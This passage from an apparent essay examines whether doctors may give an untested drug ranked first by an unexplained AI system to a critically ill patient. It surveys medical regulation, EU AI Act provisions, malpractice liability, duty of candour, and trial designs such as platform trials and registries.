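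The previous version, from 2013, allowed an unproven intervention if the doctor judged that it offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The 2024 text instead requires the doctor to weigh the possible risks and benefits. This is a better test for the woman, since all three drugs offer some hope but drug C would lower her odds. Drug A would pass with a little supporting evidence, while drug B would need good evidence. The AI system's ranking should not count as the expert advice, because the doctor needs advice about that ranking.

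The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its rules for epidemics. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, doctors gave a few patients ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies that, like drug C, had not yet been tested in humans. But in one experiment ZMapp had saved all 18 infected monkeys that received it, even when treatment began five days after infection.

WHO guidance from 2016, which a longer document developed in 2022, calls this kind of treatment "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", or MEURI. It sets these conditions:

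- no proven treatment exists, and researchers cannot start a trial immediately
- at least laboratory or animal data support the drug's safety and effectiveness
- a qualified scientific committee has recommended the use, having judged that the likely benefits outweigh the risks
- national authorities and an ethics committee have approved it
- the patient consents, and doctors have the resources to limit the risks
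- doctors monitor the results and share them quickly

The woman's illness is not an outbreak, so these conditions do not apply to her doctors. If they did, the ranking alone would not be enough to meet them for any of the three drugs. Drug C could in principle meet them with animal results like ZMapp's, but such results do not guarantee that a drug will help patients. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, about half the patients who received ZMapp died, compared with about a third of those who received either of two newer antibody treatments. The trial had no untreated group, so it could not show whether ZMapp was better than nothing.

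### Europe and the UK courts

An EU regulation from 2004 lets member states offer an unauthorised medicine to a group of patients whose disease is life-threatening or seriously debilitating and who have no satisfactory authorised treatment. The medicine must be in clinical trials or awaiting authorisation. National authorities run the programmes, and the EMA can recommend how to use the medicine and for whom. The regulation could cover drug B if its trials continue, but not drug C.

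For named-patient supply, EU law lets member states exempt a medicine that a health professional orders for an individual patient under the professional's direct personal responsibility. The order must be unsolicited, so that companies cannot use the exemption to market unauthorised drugs. The EU provision sets no minimum evidence of benefit, though national rules may. The doctors might get drug B this way. For drug C, they would need a manufacturer willing to make it for one patient, and they are very unlikely to find one.

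In the UK, when a patient cannot decide and the people around her disagree, judges become involved and ask what is in her best interests. The most famous case concerned Charlie Gard, a baby born in 2016 with a rare genetic disease that left his cells short of energy. He could not breathe without a ventilator, and his brain was badly damaged. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, a powder that his carers could have added to his food.

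Unlike the woman's doctors, Charlie's parents had the support of an expert who could explain why the treatment might work, the American neurologist Michio Hirano. The treatment supplied building blocks for the DNA that Charlie's cells could not make properly, and it had helped some patients with a related disease that mainly affects the muscles. But nobody had tried it on a person, or even a mouse, with Charlie's form of the disease, and Hirano accepted that it could not reverse structural damage to the brain.

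In April 2017 Mr Justice Francis ruled that the treatment was not in Charlie's best interests and that doctors could withdraw the ventilator. He did not doubt that Hirano had a theory, but he concluded that the prospect of benefit was too small to justify keeping Charlie on a ventilator when Charlie might be in pain. The Court of Appeal rejected the parents' argument that a court should overrule them only to prevent significant harm. Further appeals failed, and Charlie died that July.

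In 2002, by contrast, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss had ruled that doctors could infuse pentosan polysulphate into the brains of two teenagers who were dying of variant CJD, the human form of "mad cow disease". Pentosan was an old drug with other uses, and animal experiments suggested that it might slow the disease. She accepted that it would not cure them, but she thought that even a chance of slightly longer life was worth having when no other treatment existed. One of them, Jonathan Simms, lived until 2011, remarkably long for someone with that disease, although a single case cannot show that the drug was responsible.

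A court that applied the same legal test to the woman would probably allow drug A if her blood test was positive. She would remain in intensive care anyway, so trying the drug would add little burden. In England and Wales, her sister could not consent for her unless the woman or a court had given the sister that power, but the doctors would have to consult the sister about what the woman would have wanted. Courts will not order doctors to give a treatment that the doctors believe is wrong for the patient, so the doctors could still refuse to prescribe drug A on those grounds.

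| Rule | Evidence of benefit | Who must agree, besides the patient or her representative | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label prescribing | Scientific rationale and medical evidence, as advice | Doctor, hospital | Yes, with some support | No | No |
| US expanded access | Potential benefit that justifies the risk | Doctor, company, FDA, ethics committee | Not needed | Possibly, with support | Very unlikely |
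| Right to Try Act | None for the patient's own disease | Doctor, company | No, already approved | Only if in a late trial or awaiting approval | No |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Benefits weighed against risks and burdens | Doctor, after expert advice | Yes, with some support | Possibly, with good support | No |
| MEURI (outbreaks only) | At least laboratory or animal data | Scientific and ethics committees, authorities | With such data | With such data | Only with very strong data |
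| EU compassionate use | Drug in trials or awaiting authorisation | Company, national authority | Not needed | Possibly | No |
| UK best-interests test | Prospect of benefit worth the burden | Doctors, or a court in a dispute | Yes, with some support | Possibly, with good support | No |

### Who proposed the drug

None of these rules requires a doctor to report who or what first suggested the treatment, though several require a particular person to take responsibility for it. A doctor or the drug's developer must apply for expanded access, and a health professional must order a drug supplied for a named patient. MEURI comes closest to regulating the proposal, because a scientific committee has to recommend the use. But the committee could recommend a drug that a computer had found, as long as laboratory or animal data supported it.

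The rules' omission of a recommendation's source is only weak evidence that the source does not matter. Officials wrote most of these rules when only a person could suggest a treatment, so they had no reason to ask who or what had suggested it. They may also have assumed that the doctor applying for a drug could explain why she wanted it.

The rules on conflicts of interest show a problem with that assumption. The Right to Try Act bars the manufacturer from paying the doctor for certifying that the patient qualifies. But the manufacturer could own the AI system that ranked its drug first, and the Act would not require anyone to disclose that. The woman's doctors should find out who built the system and who paid for it, even if the law doesn't require them to.

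Most of the rules require some reason to expect a benefit, and if the system doesn't explain its recommendation, the doctor may have nothing to write except that it ranked the drug first. But the reason can also come from other evidence. If the blood test is positive, she can cite the result and what is known about how the drug works, and no rule would require her to explain the ranking as well.

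### A known cause in place of a large trial

The FDA has recently become more willing to let an understanding of a disease make up for a shortage of patients. The change followed the treatment of a baby known as KJ, who was born in 2024 with a faulty gene that let toxic ammonia build up in his blood. Doctors in Philadelphia gave him a gene-editing treatment made for his mutation, after which he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions* reports that two FDA leaders used his case in November 2025 to argue for a new way to assess treatments for diseases too rare for a randomised trial.

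A draft followed in February 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) mainly covers gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. A developer who uses the framework has to:

- identify a specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease
- make a treatment that targets it, or something close to it in the chain of causes
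- know well what happens to patients without treatment
- confirm that the treatment reached its target
- show that patients improved

Developers must still provide substantial evidence that the treatment works. The FDA expects that one well-controlled study with supporting evidence could be enough, and that this could be the first study in humans. Researchers may be able to compare patients with their own earlier condition or with records of untreated patients, instead of using a separate control group. The comparison can be fairly simple if the improvement is dramatic, quick and unlikely to have happened by itself.

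When a disease has a known cause, a few patients can provide some of the evidence that would otherwise take a large trial. Suppose every untreated child with a certain mutation gets steadily worse. If doctors correct the mutation in four children, confirm the correction in the laboratory and see all four improve, luck is an unlikely explanation. Nobody has identified a single cause for the woman's disease, and one patient in five survives without the drug, so her recovery would be very weak evidence that the drug works.

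The draft requires evidence that patients improve, even when the cause is known. Encainide and flecainide show why this evidence is needed, because they corrected the abnormality that cardiologists had targeted but increased deaths.

Trials or a known cause of the disease can support a treatment, but an unexplained recommendation of an untested drug may have neither. The missing knowledge is then about the disease and the drug, rather than the AI system. If an opaque system picked a drug that corrected a proven cause of the woman's illness, her doctors could check this in the laboratory. The draft would require the same evidence for this drug as for one proposed by a geneticist.

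Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said that the approach could apply even to common diseases that met the criteria, according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA New Draft Guidance* (2026). Only about 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment. On October 14, 2026, the FDA announced a wider plan, the Rare Disease Framework Initiative. BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* reports that the agency wants to base its reviews on the evidence that researchers can realistically collect from small groups of patients, and to apply its standards more consistently.

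The initiative has not yet changed what anyone must prove. It began with a white paper and a request for suggestions, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) gives December 11 as the deadline for comments. The FDA released draft guidance on individualised gene editing in late October, the same week it held its first public meeting on the initiative. According to The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026), company executives at a conference that week wanted to see action before believing the promises.

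### Approval and the treatment of one patient

Arguably, none of this applies to the woman, because the FDA wrote the February draft for companies seeking approval to sell a treatment. Anna Kwilas, an FDA official, described it at a workshop as a framework for achieving approval. Approval can expose many patients to a drug for years, so it should require more evidence than a single attempt to save someone who may die this week should. The draft is also not binding. Ropes & Gray note that the FDA has recently refused several rare-disease treatments and asked for randomised trials, so the agency may be less flexible in practice than the draft suggests.

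As the objection says, drug A does not have to meet the draft's five criteria, which the FDA wrote for gene editing, and it would be a mistake to refuse the drug because nobody has met them. But the rules for treating patients before approval also accept evidence of a mechanism in place of trials. The FDA requires preliminary clinical evidence that a drug works, or evidence of "a plausible pharmacologic effect", before the drug can be supplied to a medium-sized group under expanded access. The agency took a similar view of single patients in its 2006 explanation.

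KJ's treatment is the best reply to the objection, because he received it under single-patient expanded access, before anyone had drafted the framework. As with drug C, no human had ever taken it. The FDA allowed it within about a week of the application. His doctors knew which mutation was causing the disease. They had shown that the treatment corrected this mutation in mice, and they had tested its safety in monkeys.

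An application for drug C would contain none of this. Explaining how the system had ranked the drug would make up for that only if the explanation led the doctors to a cause they could test. Drug B's completed safety trial would help with only the risk side of the FDA's comparison, and the doctors would still need a reason to expect a benefit. They need no regulator's permission to give drug A, and its risks are low enough that a positive blood test could justify giving it, even though that is far less evidence than KJ's doctors had.

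## Rules on clinical AI and the doctor's liability

Regulators in the United States and Europe have written separate rules for software that recommends treatments. Some concern whether a doctor can see the reasons for a recommendation, but none treats missing reasons as grounds for refusing a drug. The rules mostly cover what the software's maker must do before selling it. A doctor deciding about drug A is more likely to worry about being sued than about these rules.

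### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and genetic sequences
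- it works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published studies
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software

The woman's system would fail the condition about independent review. The FDA recommends that makers meet this condition by identifying the information the software uses, describing in plain language how they developed and tested it, and warning the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. In one FDA example close to the woman's case, a program ranks approved depression treatments for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It counts as a device because it does not give the doctor the full studies or show which of them best match the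 patient. A similar program that ranks cancer drugs and provides this information can be exempt.

The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition. Doctors are unlikely to have time to check the advice, and people rely more on automated suggestions when hurried. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained which decisions are time-critical. A decision that must be made within hours probably counts as time-critical, but one that can wait two days might not.

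Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but its maker has to follow the rules for medical devices, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval first. So if doctors cannot check the software's reasoning, the FDA may check the software instead. This resembles London's view that good testing can make up for a missing explanation.

The guidance governs the software and not the doctor's choice of drug. If the maker of the woman's system had ignored the device rules, the FDA could act against the maker, but her doctors could still prescribe drug A off-label. (If she died, her family's lawyer would probably bring up the missing clearance.)

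### What the EU AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that recommends treatment for a particular patient is normally a medical device under EU law, and if it uses AI it will usually count as high-risk.

*Article 14* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Users must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. The article would therefore leave the woman's doctors free to reject the ranking but would not oblige them to.

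Article 14 does not require a reason for every output. Article 13 comes closer, because it requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A strict regulator might decide that a ranking of 4,000 drugs with no explanation does not meet this requirement, and keep the system off the market. That decision would apply only to the system, so doctors who had thought of drug A without it could still prescribe the drug.

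The Act also contains a right to an explanation, in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person can ask for one if an organisation has used certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right probably would not help the woman's sister, because it covers only the systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Some hospital triage tools are on the list if they are not medical devices, according to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide*, but the Act deals with medical devices separately.

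Even if Article 86 applied, the doctors could comply without explaining the ranking. The article requires them to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. They could say that the system drew their attention to drug A and that they decided to use it because of a blood test result. If they had relied on the ranking alone, they could say very little beyond describing the system's role.

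In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, partly because the technical standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The woman's system would probably fall under the later date.

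Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the EU postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right it grants before December 2027. The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for these devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

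### Following or rejecting the advice

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the required standard and that this caused an injury. In a 2019 *JAMA* article, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen applied these principles to AI advice. The table gives their analysis for a system that recommends something other than standard care.

| Doctor's choice | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
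|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | No injury, so no liability | Liable, because the care was not standard |
| Rejects it and gives standard care | No injury, so no liability | Injury, but no liability |

On this analysis, a doctor can be held liable only for following unusual advice from the AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes its ability to suggest something better. They expected this to change if using AI became part of standard care.

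The woman's case is more favourable to a doctor who follows the advice, because the recognised treatments have already failed. Drug A would be added to her intensive care without replacing a treatment known to work. A court would have to ask whether a reasonable doctor could have tried it at that point.

English judges usually ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision, and whether that support has a logical basis. In the case of the two teenagers with variant CJD, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss said that this test should not hold back medical progress, since no innovative treatment could fully meet it. Doctors who gave drug A after a positive blood test and a specialist's advice could probably defend themselves. If they had only the ranking, they would struggle to find an expert witness who could explain why giving the drug was sensible.

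It would also be difficult to prove that either choice caused her death. Suppose the blood test is positive and 100 patients like her take drug A. On the invented figures, about 75 die, and the drug is responsible for only about two of those deaths. If the doctors withhold it from all 100, about 80 die, and the drug would have saved about seven of them. Courts normally require a claimant to show that the doctor's mistake more likely than not caused the death, and these general figures come nowhere near that. (Some US states also compensate patients for losing a smaller chance of survival.)

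But if she died of an infection soon after starting drug A, her family could point to the infection and the warning on the drug's label. If doctors withheld the drug and she died, her family would have no such evidence that it would have saved her. The law therefore makes it somewhat easier to sue over a drug doctors gave than over one they withheld.

### What mock jurors thought

Jurors decide many US malpractice trials, and they may not judge doctors as legal scholars expect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks or were ineligible for other reasons.

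Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

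Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

| Participants | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Unusual advice, accepted | Unusual advice, rejected |
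|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Rejecting the AI's unusual advice did not protect the doctor in either experiment. In the 2020 experiment, participants judged the doctor who followed the advice and gave an unusual dose slightly less harshly than the doctor who rejected it. In the later study, the difference was negligible in all three groups. If participants had cared only about standard care, they would have judged the doctor who gave the unusual dose much more harshly.

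These results are reassuring for doctors, but the woman's system is easier to attack in court than the one in the experiments. Participants in the first study learned that the AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals, and in both studies the hospital used it routinely. Her system has no record of success with untested drugs. Neither experiment varied whether the doctor could explain the advice, so they cannot show how jurors would react to a doctor who admits that nobody knows why the system recommended the drug. Unlike real jurors, participants also did not hear expert witnesses argue for each side.

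Cases have not yet settled the question of the doctor's liability. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there had been too few negligence cases involving medical AI to learn from.

### Does the law encourage doctors to withhold?

Withholding a treatment that an AI system recommends probably does expose a doctor to liability, but less than many doctors fear. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position both when they followed an AI system and when they disagreed with it. One expected the doctor to get the blame whatever the system had done. For now, a doctor has to make the decision, because neither the FDA nor any state licensing board lets a fully autonomous AI practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed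 push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

The experiments also leave out an important advantage of withholding, because their participants knew what the AI had recommended. The woman's sister would know only if somebody told her, and she is unlikely to sue over a drug she has never heard of. A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits therefore has a reason not to mention drug A, even though rejecting it might look no better to a jury than giving it.

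If the blood test were positive, a doctor who withheld drug A out of fear of liability would deny the patient a better chance of survival. The hospital can reduce that fear by arranging a quick second opinion and making clear that it will support a carefully considered decision. Her doctors would have more reason to worry about giving drug C, since a treatment likely to shorten her life would be very hard to defend.

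### What the family must hear after harm

Suppose the doctors give the woman drug A and she dies of an infection that it probably caused. In England, Regulation 20, the statutory duty of candour, requires healthcare providers to be open with patients or their families after serious safety incidents. If her death counted as one, the hospital would have to give her sister a truthful account of the known facts and apologise.

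Ibrahim and Hudson accept that this duty does not require certainty. The hospital could truthfully say that nobody knows why the system ranked drug A first, but that would fall short of the fuller account Ibrahim and Hudson think doctors owe patients after harm. In their example, a triage system missed a patient's sepsis. The system relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis, and the patient was taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. The investigators could not find out why the system had discounted her confusion, and the company refused to disclose how it weighed each symptom.

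This objection applies more strongly to that triage system than to the use of drug A. The triage system's low score caused the delay, so a large part of what the family needed to know was how the system produced that score. The woman's doctors could give her sister most of the reasons for their decision if they had relied on a blood test and a specialist's advice, but if they had relied only on the ranking, they could say almost nothing about why they expected the drug to help.

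For NHS hospitals, the statutory duty does not normally cover a death from the natural course of an illness. If the doctors withheld drug A and the woman died of her disease, the hospital would usually have no statutory duty to tell her sister that they had considered the drug.

Ibrahim and Hudson want high-risk systems to allow an audit of each individual case, and they think companies should have a legal obligation to provide the tools for one. For the woman, the hospital would need to keep:

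- the version of the system and the time the doctors ran it
- the exact patient data they entered, and any warnings about missing data
- the full ranking with its scores, and any explanation that came with it
- the checks they made, the advice they received and their estimates of benefit and risk
- what they told her sister, and what she decided
- the doses given, and what happened afterwards

The system's version and the patient data are especially useful because they let investigators run the same case again with one detail changed. In the sepsis case, they could have entered a faster heart rate or worse confusion and seen how the score changed, even if the company kept its formula secret. This could reveal a mistake that the family ought to know about, though it would not fully explain the system. Companies update their software, so before any doctor relies on a ranking, the hospital should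 get the maker to agree to keep old versions.

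## What treating one patient costs or gives later patients

The records that the hospital keeps in case something goes wrong could also help the next patient with the woman's disease, but only a little, because a single recovery or death is weak evidence about whether drug A works.

Some people conclude that doctors should give untested treatments only in trials. A good trial could show whether drug A works, and later patients would benefit from the answer. Treating patients outside trials seldom produces an answer and can delay one, because people who are sure to get a drug have little reason to join a trial that may not give it to them. This kind of delay has happened on a large scale at least once, and may have happened again during the COVID-19 pandemic.

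### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s, oncologists began giving some women with breast cancer doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy their bone marrow. They then gave each woman back marrow or stem cells they had collected from her beforehand. Early studies looked promising, but they had no comparison groups, and doctors had picked women fit enough to survive the treatment.

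In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to pay for one woman's transplant. As more insurers agreed to pay, women could have the treatment without entering a trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy. Richard Rettig and colleagues estimate in *False Hope* (2007) that more than 30,000 women had received it by the time trials showed it did not work.

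Meanwhile, one American trial took about seven years to enrol 553 women with advanced disease. Of these, 199 responded to initial chemotherapy and agreed to continue, and were randomly assigned to a transplant or ordinary chemotherapy. Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues reported in 2000 that 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38% of the chemotherapy group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial found no sign of a benefit from transplants.

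Trials in women whose cancer had not yet spread widely were a little more encouraging. *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy* cites a pooled analysis of 13 trials with 5,064 women, in which transplants delayed relapse but did not clearly help women live longer. The treatment killed 65 women in the transplant groups and four in the others. Al-Share, Assad and colleagues (2022), in *Role of High-Dose Adjuvant Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation*, point out that the trials mixed several types of breast cancer and that some subgroups may have benefited slightly. The 30,000 treatments could also have helped to settle whether those subgroups benefited, if more of the women had been in trials.

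### Plasma for COVID-19

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. In April 2020 the Mayo Clinic opened an expanded-access programme to supply it to US hospital patients with severe COVID-19. According to *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), the organisers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717 in under five months. Doctors gave plasma to 94,287 of them, about a quarter of whom died within 30 days. The programme had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have died without plasma.

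The researchers tried to address this by comparing patients who had received plasma with different levels of antibodies. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* explains that patients who received more antibodies should have done better if plasma worked. The results seemed promising. Among 3,082 patients, 22% of those who received high-antibody plasma died, compared with 30% of those who received low-antibody plasma.

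The British RECOVERY trial, which also tested baricitinib and hydroxychloroquine, began assigning patients to plasma in late May 2020. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, report the results:

| Group | Patients | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma with high antibody levels | 5,795 | 1,399 (24%) |
| Usual care | 5,763 | 1,408 (24%) |

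Ten earlier trials, with only 1,495 patients in total, had suggested that plasma might reduce deaths by about a quarter. Adding RECOVERY's patients lowered that estimate to 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. At least one other plasma trial then stopped enrolling, according to *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*.

RECOVERY's plasma comparison was about a ninth of the size of the American programme. If American hospitals had randomised even that share of their patients, they might have learned months earlier whether plasma worked. It is less clear whether they could have done so. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma Programme* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 45.5% of 2,239 participating sites had started a randomised drug trial in the two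 years before the pandemic, but only 3.5% started one of plasma. Some sites may have preferred the programme because it was easier than running a trial. However, more than two-thirds started no COVID-19 trial while the programme was running, so many of their patients would have received no plasma without it.

The programme also showed that plasma was fairly safe, since serious reactions followed fewer than 1% of transfusions. It provided much weaker evidence about whether plasma worked.

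### What a dying patient owes to others

Both histories involve common illnesses, so researchers could have found enough patients for large trials. The woman's disease is rare. Suppose drug A raises survival from 20% to 25% in patients with a positive blood test. A trial would need about 2,200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 100 such patients fell ill each year and all of them joined, recruitment would take 22 years. Withholding drug A from her to protect a trial that nobody will run would not help later patients.

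Even where a trial is possible, a dying patient has no duty to give up her chance of survival for later patients. She may choose to join the trial for their sake, and many patients do. But a doctor who refused her a drug that would probably help, only because others would learn nothing from her recovery, would be treating her as a source of data.

The argument for trials is a stronger objection to a general practice of giving untested treatments than to treating one patient. The 30,000 women who had transplants outside trials together delayed the answer by years, though each alone delayed it by almost nothing. The same could happen if hospitals everywhere began following AI recommendations for a common illness such as sepsis. Drug B differs from drug A here because its maker may have only enough for a trial, and regulators already require that expanded access not interfere with one.

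Treating patients outside a trial can also produce evidence. In *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines*, Polak, Cucchi and colleagues (2022) count 49 approvals in the US or Europe up to 2018 that relied at least partly on expanded-access data. One was for cholic acid, which treats rare disorders in which the body cannot make bile acids properly. All the evidence for that approval came from two expanded-access programmes, with 63 and 22 patients.

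The woman's doctors can learn more from her treatment if they plan it in advance. Before the first dose, they should write down her chance of survival, what would count as improvement and when they would stop. They should also measure the protein that drug A is supposed to block, both then and a few days later. If the protein disappears and she gets no better, that counts against the theory. If she improves while the protein stays high, the drug may be working in some other way, or she may be recovering on her own.

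### When it is fair to randomise

Randomising patients seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to give each patient the treatment she thinks best. The usual answer is that a trial is fair if there is "equipoise", meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. On an older view, the doctor herself had to be undecided. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that such uncertainty is too fragile, since a hunch or the first few results would end it.

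Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise" instead, which exists when the expert community honestly disagrees, or would disagree once it saw the evidence for a new treatment. A doctor who prefers one treatment may still randomise her patients if she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also be good enough to settle the disagreement. Freedman rejected the idea that patients should accept worse treatment for the sake of science. He also thought patients were entitled to decline a trial because they trusted their own doctor's judgement.

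The idea still has critics. In a *BMJ* debate thirty years later, Rid and Miller called the requirement a mistake from the start. Hey, London and Weijer defended it, partly because the alternatives would demand more altruism from patients. (This is the same London who defends opaque systems.)

An unexplained ranking does not create clinical equipoise by itself. Freedman gave ethical weight to a preference only if it was based on public evidence that could convince other clinicians, which excludes a hunch. He thought it unethical to test a treatment in a trial if no expert supports it, as with the quack cancer remedy Laetrile. Specialists who have never thought about drug A do not disagree about it, and the AI system is not a colleague whose opinion they must respect.

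On the invented figures, giving drug A on the ranking alone would lower the woman's chance of survival only from 20% to 19.6%, so randomising her would do her very little harm. But thousands of other drugs could be similarly good candidates for a trial, and there are too few patients with her disease to test them all. A positive blood test would make drug A a stronger candidate, because some specialists would probably then favour it while others still doubted it.

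Experts can also disagree about whether software of this kind finds useful drugs or mostly produces false leads. A trial could settle that by enrolling patients with many diseases and randomly offering half of them the system's first choice in addition to their usual care. A specialist would first have to remove any drug as dangerous as drug C. Nobody would need to explain the system's rankings, and the trial could draw on far more patients than a trial of one drug for one rare disease.

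### Trials that could test the system's suggestions

RECOVERY is an adaptive platform trial, which tests several treatments at once and can add or drop them during the trial. A doctor or researcher entered a patient's details on a website and marked any treatment that was unavailable or unsafe for that patient. The website then assigned the patient at random. At first, half the patients in the plasma comparison received plasma and half received usual care. In September 2020 the researchers added an antibody drug as a third option.

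The same patient could also enter a separate comparison of aspirin with usual care and, if her condition got worse, another of the drug tocilizumab, so she could help answer three questions. An independent committee reviewed the results during the trial, and plasma recruitment ended in January 2021 after the committee advised that enrolling more patients was unlikely to change the answer.

REMAP-CAP, an international platform trial in intensive care, changes the odds of assignment as results come in, so that new patients are more likely to receive the treatments that seem to be working. In 2021 its researchers reported that 28% of critically ill COVID-19 patients given tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of those given usual care. So randomised trials are possible even in patients who are too ill to wait long for a decision. In both trials, a representative could also consent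 for patients who were unable to.

A platform trial could test an AI system's top suggestion for sepsis or severe pneumonia within months. It could not do the same for the woman's disease unless it grouped her with patients who have other inflammatory diseases.

A second design, the "n-of-1" trial, needs only one patient. She takes the drug for some periods and a placebo for others, in random order, without knowing which is which. This works if the illness is stable and the drug acts and wears off quickly. In 2018, Bas Stunnenberg and colleagues used the method to test mexiletine, an old heart-rhythm drug, in 30 people with a rare disease that stiffens the muscles. The combined results showed that the drug helped.

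It would be useless for the woman while she is in intensive care, because her condition changes from hour to hour and she could die during a placebo period, before the comparison is complete. If she recovers but still has mild symptoms months later, her doctors might use it to find out whether she needs to keep taking drug A, provided a relapse would not be dangerous.

### A registry of every suggestion

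A registry could supply the track record that the woman's doctors lack if it recorded each suggestion on the day the system made it, whether or not the doctors followed it. This should be easier than recording colleagues' hunches, because software can log every suggestion automatically. Each entry would need the drug's score, the doctors' forecast of survival without the drug, their decision and their reason. The hospital would add the outcome later.

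The declined suggestions are useful because they help to check the doctors' forecasts. Suppose the registry contains 300 suggestions, with these results:

| Doctors' decision | Patients | Survivors forecast without the drug | Actual survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion | 120 | 31 (26%) | 36 (30%) |
| Declined it | 180 | 36 (20%) | 36 (20%) |

Of the patients given the drugs the system recommended, 30% survived, compared with 20% of those who went without. But doctors gave the drugs to patients who were already more likely to live, so the right comparison is with the 26% survival forecast for the treated patients. The forecasts were accurate for the untreated patients, which is a reason to trust them for the treated ones. About five more treated patients survived than forecast, and chance alone would produce at least that many extra survivors about one time in five. If the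 registry were ten times as large and the percentages stayed the same, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

With enough entries, researchers could also turn the system's scores into calibrated probabilities.

A registry cannot fully replace randomisation. Doctors may decline a suggestion because a patient looks frail in a way the forecast doesn't take into account. They can address this by randomising patients within the registry when they are undecided. Swedish cardiologists did this in their national heart registry, randomly assigning 7,244 heart attack patients to have a clot sucked out or not, and reported in 2013 that the procedure did not reduce deaths within 30 days.

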